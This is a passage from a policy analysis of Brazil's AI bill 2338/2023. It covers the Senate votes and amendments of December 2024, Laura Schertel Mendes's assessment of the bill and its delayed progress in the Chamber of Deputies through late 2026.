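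Article 77 is the main obstacle. Marcos Rogério (2024), in *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, proposed that aspects of online content circulation that may affect free expression be regulated "only" through specific legislation. He expressly included the use of AI to moderate and recommend content. He based this on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires that restrictions on expression be set out in law. He wrote that he wanted to prevent interference through lower-level rules, and a regulator's addition to the high-risk list would be such a rule.

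In practice, putting feeds back on the high-risk list would probably take a new law. A regulator might reasonably argue that article 77 does not apply to an impact assessment of a feed's effect on children's sleep, because the assessment does not affect anyone's freedom of expression. But a platform would have a strong case in court, because the article names content recommendation and its author explained what he was trying to stop.

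Article 77 is hard to reconcile with Gomes's defence of the open list, because it gives large platforms much of the advantage he had wanted to deny to companies left off the list.

### The committee's vote and the agreement of 5 December

The committee met from 10.12 to 11.30 on 5 December. Sixteen members attended besides Viana, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), and eight senators spoke in the debate. Rogério Carvalho called the understanding to leave disagreements for the floor a "great agreement". Rodrigues said he wanted to reopen amendments 153 and 157 on the floor, and Marcos Rogério said he would defend them.

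After the symbolic vote, the committee approved two urgency motions, one from Rodrigues and one from Carvalho. Rodrigues had hoped the full Senate would vote on the bill the same day, but it approved only the urgency and postponed the vote on the bill to 10 December.

Pacheco said he had allowed the postponement because several senators wanted time to study the text. In return, Gomes said, the parties would withdraw their requests for separate votes. He explained that they accepted this because the Chamber could still improve the bill and the Senate would then discuss it again. This made the floor debate that both sides had promised each other in committee much less likely.

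### The floor session of 10 December

By the time the session opened, senators had filed 45 more amendments, numbers 200 to 244. Esperidião Amin, of the Progressistas party, had withdrawn 14 of his own. Senado Federal's *179ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária* (2024) records that Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. One would have replaced the whole bill with a 16-article text, and another would have deleted its chapter on the rights of affected people.

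Two of Costa's amendments would have reversed changes made in committee. Number 217 would have restored the high-risk entry for internet applications, and number 218 the criterion in articles 15 and 31. Gomes repeated that the entry was too generic, but he also refused to remove the remaining references to information integrity.

Eduardo Girão, of the Novo party, tried to postpone the vote again. He wanted a special debate the following Monday and a vote on the Tuesday, and he listed eleven organisations to invite, all business associations or groups close to business. Pacheco refused, citing the jurists' 12 public hearings, the committee's 14 and the floor debate of 11 June.

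Three parties had requested separate votes that day, despite the agreement. All three withdrew them:

| Party | Amendment | Subject | Reason for withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL | 229, Carlos Portinho | Copyright rules | Gomes confirmed that every party would withdraw |
| PT | 243, Rogério Carvalho and others | AI systems that put minors at risk | Agreement with Gomes; a separate bill on children online was already in the Chamber |
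| Progressistas | 239, Esperidião Amin | High-risk criteria and the coordinating authority's powers | Gomes changed the wording on the SIA |

The PT had requested a separate vote on child protection, where it had support on the right, rather than on either of Costa's amendments about platforms. Damares Alves, a conservative senator who had signed Carvalho's amendment, said they had come under heavy pressure over it that day, but didn't say from whom. She accepted the amendment's withdrawal because Bill 2628/2022, by Alessandro Vieira, dealt with children's safety online, and she hoped the deputies would adjust both bills.

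Amin obtained the only change to the text. He compared the SIA to Orwell's Big Brother and argued that, under the constitution, only the president can propose creating such a body. Article 44, which had established the SIA outright, now authorises the executive to establish it. The new wording may avoid a constitutional challenge, but the bill's supervisory system now depends on a further decision by the government.

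Amin also proposed a list of uses that should not count as high-risk, including narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work for an assessment. Gomes replied that his staff had noted the suggestions and would work them into the text. But the wording put to the vote changed only article 44, and Amin was still waiting to hear which of his suggestions Gomes would use.

In their speeches, senators interpreted the bill differently. Girão still saw a risk of "disguised censorship" in the high-risk category, although the platforms had been removed from it five days earlier. Viana replied that no line of the bill threatened free expression, and asked why the law should not require AI makers to have their systems remove content that encourages teenagers to kill themselves. The entry deleted from the high-risk list would have been the most obvious basis for examining that risk on social networks. Costa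 said he would have liked social networks on the list, but he called the bill the best the Senate could produce at that moment and voted for it.

Senator Weverton, who was presiding, then asked those in favour to remain as they were. He announced three votes against, from Cleitinho, Girão and Hamilton Mourão, a former vice-president of Brazil. Magno Malta soon asked to have his opposition recorded, so the official file lists four opponents. Malta worried about the SIA and doubted that another regulator would do its job. Girão objected to the haste, the copyright rules and the vagueness of "high-risk". Cleitinho and Mourão did not explain their votes in the debate.

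Nobody recorded how many senators were in the chamber for the AI bill or how many supported it. The Senate has 81 members, and 56 had voted on a central bank nomination earlier in the session, but it would be wrong to subtract the four senators named as opponents from either figure and report the result as 77 to 4 or 52 to 4. No party insisted on a recorded count, and the government and the main opposition party were both willing to let the bill go forward. That was an achievement for Gomes, given how far apart the two had been in July.

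Senators could be willing to let the bill go forward without supporting all of its contents. Izalci Lucas praised it but warned that retroactive copyright payments would cause serious problems, and Marcos Pontes welcomed it but listed risks he wanted the deputies to address. The vote is even weaker evidence of senators' views on recommendation algorithms. The full Senate never voted separately on whether to classify these as high-risk, because approving Gomes's text disposed of all the remaining amendments together.

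## Mendes's assessment and how well it holds

Laura Schertel Mendes has commented on the bill at several stages since she presented the jurists' draft. In December 2023, a year before the Senate vote, she and Beatriz Kira of the University of Sussex wrote about what they hoped the Senate would do with it. In July 2025, she gave a fuller assessment of the text the Senate had passed, in an article for the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo with Bruno Bioni and Virgilio Almeida. In January 2026, she discussed the bill's prospects in the Chamber with CGI.br, the committee of officials, companies, academics and civil society groups that steers internet policy in Brazil.

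The bill grew out of a draft by Mendes's commission of jurists, and Gomes thanked her by name in committee. Bioni, who founded the research group Data Privacy Brasil, also sat on the commission. Almeida is a former secretary for informatics policy at the science ministry. All three know the subject well, but Mendes and Bioni are partly judging their own proposal.

### What she wanted from the Senate

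Mendes and Kira (2023), in *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, started from Brazil's inequality. They noted that 90 per cent of the people arrested through facial recognition in 2019 were Black, and wanted rules that reflected who is harmed by such errors. They acknowledged that the bill "mirrors the EU AI Act in many aspects", including its risk tiers and much of its high-risk list. In their view, the main difference was that the bill gave individuals rights and ways to enforce them before courts and regulators. They gave the same reason for its liability rules.

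Mendes and Kira were worried about an alternative text that Marcos Pontes had presented that month. It dropped the chapters on rights and governance as well as algorithmic impact assessments, which they called the foundation of any risk-based approach. Compared with Pontes's text, the version the Senate passed was a success for Mendes. It kept all three elements and added the rules on generative AI that she and Kira had hoped for. But Gomes removed the liability rules, limited the rights to an explanation and to contest decisions, and loosened the impact assessment. The final EU law also gave people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. The difference between the Brazilian bill and the EU law that Mendes and Kira had stressed in 2023 was therefore smaller by the end of 2024.

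Mendes and Kira also argued that Europe's reason for leaving social media recommendation systems off its high-risk list did not apply in Brazil. European legislators had left them off because another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already covered the systemic risks of large platforms. Brazil had no such law, and its own platform bill, 2630/2020, had stalled. Mendes and Kira called the topic critical, especially with municipal elections due in 2024, but did not say outright that Brazil should classify recommendation systems as high-risk.

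The Senate nevertheless left them out. Brazil has since passed ECA Digital, a law on children's online safety, which partly fills the gap, but only for minors.

### How European is the bill?

The Folha article *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, by Bioni, Mendes and Almeida, largely defends the Senate text. They wrote that the text is in no way a copy of the EU law, so critics cannot simply reuse their objections to that law. As evidence, they mainly cited the process, including public hearings, four substitute texts and a "metamorphosis" in the Senate. The Senate's record confirms the number of substitute texts, but they date the jurists' commission a year too late.

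A bill can go through four versions and still resemble its model, so a comparison of the contents is a better test.

| Subject | EU AI Act | Bill 2338/2023, Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Include harmful manipulation, social scoring, some crime prediction and most live facial recognition by police in public | A similar list, plus autonomous weapons |
| High-risk systems before release | Formal conformity assessment and CE mark | Impact assessment and documentation, but no equivalent mark |
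| Systemic risk | Presumed above a threshold of computing power used in training | No threshold; the developer assesses the risk first |
| Copyright in training | Duty to respect opt-outs and publish a summary | A right to refuse, a summary and payment |
| Supervision | National authorities, with a European AI Office for general-purpose models | Sector regulators, with the ANPD as coordinator |

The Senate's revisions moved the bill closer to the EU law in some respects and further from it in others. The bans on crime prediction and live biometric identification, which Gomes added in 2024, have close counterparts there, as does the idea of systemic risk, but payment for training data does not. "Copy" is therefore the wrong word, though someone who objects to Europe's risk tiers or its duties on model developers can fairly raise many of the same objections to Brazil's bill.

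Bioni and colleagues also called the bill less prescriptive than the EU law, which they described as a tome of more than 200 pages that could soon be obsolete. They cited Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, on the damage that rigid rules may do to Europe's competitiveness. The Brazilian text is shorter, but it leaves a lot to later regulation, including the form of training-data summaries, the details of labelling and the simplified rules for open-source systems. Companies won't know how prescriptive the regime is until regulators have settled these details.

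The Institute of Brazilian Lawyers (IAB) reviewed the bill's 4 July 2024 version and found it extremely complex, with detailed technical regulation. It argued that rules based on technological standards quickly go out of date, and preferred general principles backed by agile enforcement. Gomes later lightened the text, so the criticism is weaker against the version that passed, but it still applies to the documentation duties for high-risk systems and for models with systemic risk.

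The three authors went too far in describing the Brazilian approach as *ex post*, meaning that regulators act on how people are already using AI. The bill imposes many duties earlier, above all on developers of general-purpose and generative AI. The description fits other systems better because their preliminary assessment is now voluntary, although that leaves regulators with fewer records to work from later.

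### Who would supervise AI

The most distinctive part of the Brazilian design is its reliance on existing regulators, which Bioni and colleagues expected to lower costs over time. They contrasted this approach with the European AI Office and with Spain, which set up a dedicated AI agency. They somewhat overstated the contrast, because Spain's agency was a national choice and the EU law itself gives financial supervisors responsibility for many high-risk systems that banks use.

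Some of the bill's business critics also support the Brazilian design. Henrique Faulhaber, who represents companies on CGI.br, praised the design's decentralised structure at the January 2026 meeting, according to CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 23 de janeiro de 2026* (2026). In the same remarks, he warned that the bill should not restrict innovation too much or clash with how companies actually use AI.

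A second bill could alter this structure. The government proposed creating the SIA through its own bill, 6237/2025, to avoid the constitutional objection that Esperidião Amin had raised in the Senate. At the same meeting, Juliana Oms, an adviser to CGI.br, explained that the government's version adds "development" to the system's name and purpose and puts a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence, made up of ministries and the ANPD, at the top. In the Senate text, the ANPD holds the highest regulatory powers. Both bills provide for an advisory council and a committee of experts and scientists.

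If Congress adopts the government's version, sector regulators could still supervise AI in their own fields, but ministers would have much more influence over the system as a whole. The July 2025 description of the SIA would then be out of date on who leads it.

### Can regulation promote innovation?

Bioni and colleagues rejected the idea that "to regulate is to kill innovation". They argued that clear rules give companies legal certainty, especially alongside public support for science and technology, and that the bill puts the heaviest duties on the riskiest uses. A system that automates irrigation and fertiliser on a farm would need no algorithmic impact assessment, while one that decides who gets social assistance would face stricter requirements. They also cited the economist Daron Acemoglu, who has argued, in work with various co-authors, that technology brings broad prosperity only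 with suitable rights and institutions.

The irrigation example counters the claim that the bill burdens every company that uses AI. It doesn't address the burden on companies whose products are high-risk, or on start-ups that train generative models and have to negotiate with rights holders. The social assistance example also depends on a part of the bill that needs revision. CGI.br's advisers found that article 13, on banned uses, and article 14, on high-risk uses, treat access to services and public policies inconsistently, and they proposed rewording both.

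The authors' main example of regulation that helped innovation was Pix, the instant payment system that Brazil's central bank launched in 2020. They attributed it to a strong regulatory environment and collaboration between the central bank and financial institutions. They saw the same logic in the bill's use of co-regulation and sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

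Pix is good evidence that a strong regulator and rapid innovation can coexist. But the central bank also built the system, runs it and required large banks to join, whereas Bill 2338/2023 mostly sets rules for how companies assess and document systems they build themselves. A closer equivalent would be public computing power or shared datasets, which would need money and institutions as well as rules. Mendes seems to have recognised this weakness. In January 2026 she agreed with Cristiane Rauen, of the development and industry ministry, that the bill's chapter on promoting innovation was not robust enough.

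The authors also wrote that various sectors supported the Brazilian model. That is true, though the support was uneven. Two days before the committee's vote in December 2024, Brasil de Fato listed the CNI, Google and Meta among those resisting the bill, though according to Gomes the CNI had softened its position by the day of the vote. In a later study, the Minas Gerais industry federation, FIEMG (2025), praised the bill's requirement for effective human supervision. An organisation can welcome one provision and still want lighter duties elsewhere, so these examples don't show general support from industry.

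### The Goiás law as an alternative

Some people had promoted a state law from Goiás, in central Brazil, as a model for the country. Bioni and colleagues compared it to Texas's strategy of deregulating to attract Silicon Valley companies. As they describe it, the law protects the rights of AI developers and operators instead of those of affected people. Two of its chapters aim to attract data centres, with hints of simpler environmental rules but no clear guarantee of computing capacity for Brazilian companies or universities. A unit under the state's government secretariat would enforce the law, and they thought this exposed enforcement to political interference.

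Their objection about rights is the strongest. A state that wants investment may reasonably focus on developers, but a similar national law would leave a person refused a benefit by an algorithm with little to rely on beyond existing law. The authors also warned that Brazil would export data and natural resources while importing systems unsuited to its population, and cited faulty facial recognition in Goiás as an example.

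Several of these criticisms apply to the federal project too, though less strongly:

- **Data centres.** Gomes accepted incentives for them in November 2024. In January 2026, according to Oms, the government and the Chamber's rapporteur were trying to attach a special tax regime for data centres, known as Redata, to the bill.
- **Political interference.** A national council of ministries could raise the same concern as a state secretariat, although the ANPD and the sector regulators would provide some counterweight.
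- **Facial recognition.** CGI.br's advisers found the police exceptions to the ban on live biometric identification too broad, wanted to remove them and noted that the bill doesn't class the exempted systems as high-risk.

The last point matters most for Mendes's position, because in 2023 she and Kira cited wrongful arrests to explain why Brazil needed the law.

### What the authors asked deputies to add

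Although they defended the Senate text, Bioni and colleagues asked the Chamber to improve it in five areas:

- data governance, with "data spaces" that let organisations share compatible data for training AI;
- a stronger role in the SIA for Cade, Brazil's competition authority, against monopolistic practices;
- funds for digital literacy and for licensing works protected by copyright and other intellectual property;
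- support for open systems and for public-interest projects that serve industrial policy;
- compulsory periodic review of the national AI plan.

Most of these would help Brazilian developers compete, and the licensing fund would address one of the better objections to the copyright chapter, its cost to small firms. Mendes returned to the first, interoperability, in January 2026, when she told CGI.br that it was as important as protecting rights because it would make the AI market more competitive. Deputies have taken up the second through a different bill, which would extend Cade's powers over large digital platforms and create new duties for companies of systemic importance. Vilanova (2026), in *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana*, reported on 17 November that the vote on that bill would probably be delayed by a week.

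None of the five improvements would restore what the Senate had removed. The authors praise the Senate's improvements, but their account is incomplete because they do not mention that it took recommendation algorithms off the high-risk list. Mendes had called that subject critical nineteen months earlier. They may have avoided it for tactical reasons, since they were trying to persuade deputies to pass the bill and this had been one of its most divisive provisions. They might also have thought a platform law was the better place for it.

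Critics who find the bill too weak, including the Coalizão Direitos na Rede and its more than 50 member organisations, have focused on such losses. The CGI.br advisers proposed putting credit scoring back on the high-risk list. Marcelo Fornazin, an academic member of the committee, supported this because banks might otherwise restrict credit for people on low incomes. The advisers also wanted a ban on AI systems that enable sexual images of people without their consent, and an open list of banned uses so that the law could keep up with technology.

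These proposals would strengthen the text without changing its basic design, so they are compatible with Mendes's view that the design is sound. But they suggest that the Senate gave up more to reach agreement than readers of the Folha article would realise.

### Her forecasts for the Chamber

The special committee on the bill dates from April 2025. Its work plan (Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025) named Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, of the Progressistas party, as rapporteur. It scheduled hearings from June to September, followed by a report and a vote. Carneiro and Fernandes's *Informação Técnica* records that the committee was still holding seminars in late November, when it met in Fortaleza. Ribeiro had not published his report when Mendes spoke to CGI.br on 23 January 2026.

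As paraphrased in the minutes of that meeting, she said the most important thing was to approve certain pillars and leave the details, which needed deeper debate, for later. There was already some consensus on the wording, and she thought agreement was possible even on copyright. She expected the Chamber to be harder than the Senate but believed the consensus could survive there. She also suggested that CGI.br ask to talk with the rapporteur so that he would publish his text in time for a proper debate.

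There is a good case for settling the pillars first, because AI changes quickly and a Congress that tries to fix every detail may never finish. But some of the disputed details determine how much the pillars protect people. The right to contest a high-risk decision is of little use to someone if the system that made the decision is not on the high-risk list. If Congress postpones a detail, regulators will probably decide it, in a process that large companies have more resources to follow than most citizens do.

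Mendes's prediction that the bill would face a harder path in the Chamber than in the Senate has held up. The Senate passed it 19 months after Pacheco introduced it, and the Chamber has now had it for longer than that. She was less accurate about timing. Ramon Costa, another CGI.br adviser, told the meeting that both Bioni and Mendes had seen a tendency towards a vote soon after Congress returned from recess. Cristiano Flôres, a business representative, was more accurate in doubting that there would be a vote before the end of the electoral period.

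Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, tried to hold a vote in June. PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026) reported on 8 June that he wanted the committee to vote by the next day and the full Chamber by the end of the month. On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week, saying that Ribeiro had not finished the report, other business was blocking the agenda, and the Chamber needed to talk to the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By mid-July, Congress had put the vote off until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

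Bitencourt (2026), in *Marco Legal da IA deve avançar no Congresso após eleições*, attributed the delay to a rift between President Lula and Davi Alcolumbre, Pacheco's successor as president of the Senate, after senators rejected Lula's nominee to the Supreme Court. Motta saw no point in hurrying a bill that would have to go back to Alcolumbre's Senate. Lula and Alcolumbre made peace shortly before the elections, and a person close to the government expected the bill to move again. Mendes was right that the Chamber would be difficult, but disagreement about AI was only part of the problem, and the reported obstacle was largely the poor relationship between the president and the Senate.

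It is not yet clear whether her forecast on copyright will hold. Senado Notícias reported in *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) that experts and government representatives at a debate in August 2026 agreed that the law should protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation. Almost everyone can accept that principle, but there is no sign yet of agreement on the harder questions of who pays, how much and for which uses.

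Deputies have meanwhile advanced some of the same ideas in a separate bill on the rights of consumers who use AI, which the Chamber's science and technology committee approved in June 2026. The bill provides for transparency, human review of automated decisions and audits against discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). This suggests that the rights Mendes regards as a pillar have support in at least one Chamber committee. The separate bill also creates a risk that Congress will regulate AI through several overlapping laws.

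The general AI bill was still under discussion in the Chamber on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reports that it was still there on 5 November, and it was probably there in early December too. The deputies elected in October take office in February 2027. If the current Chamber doesn't vote before then, Mendes and the bill's other supporters will have to rebuild their consensus with new members.
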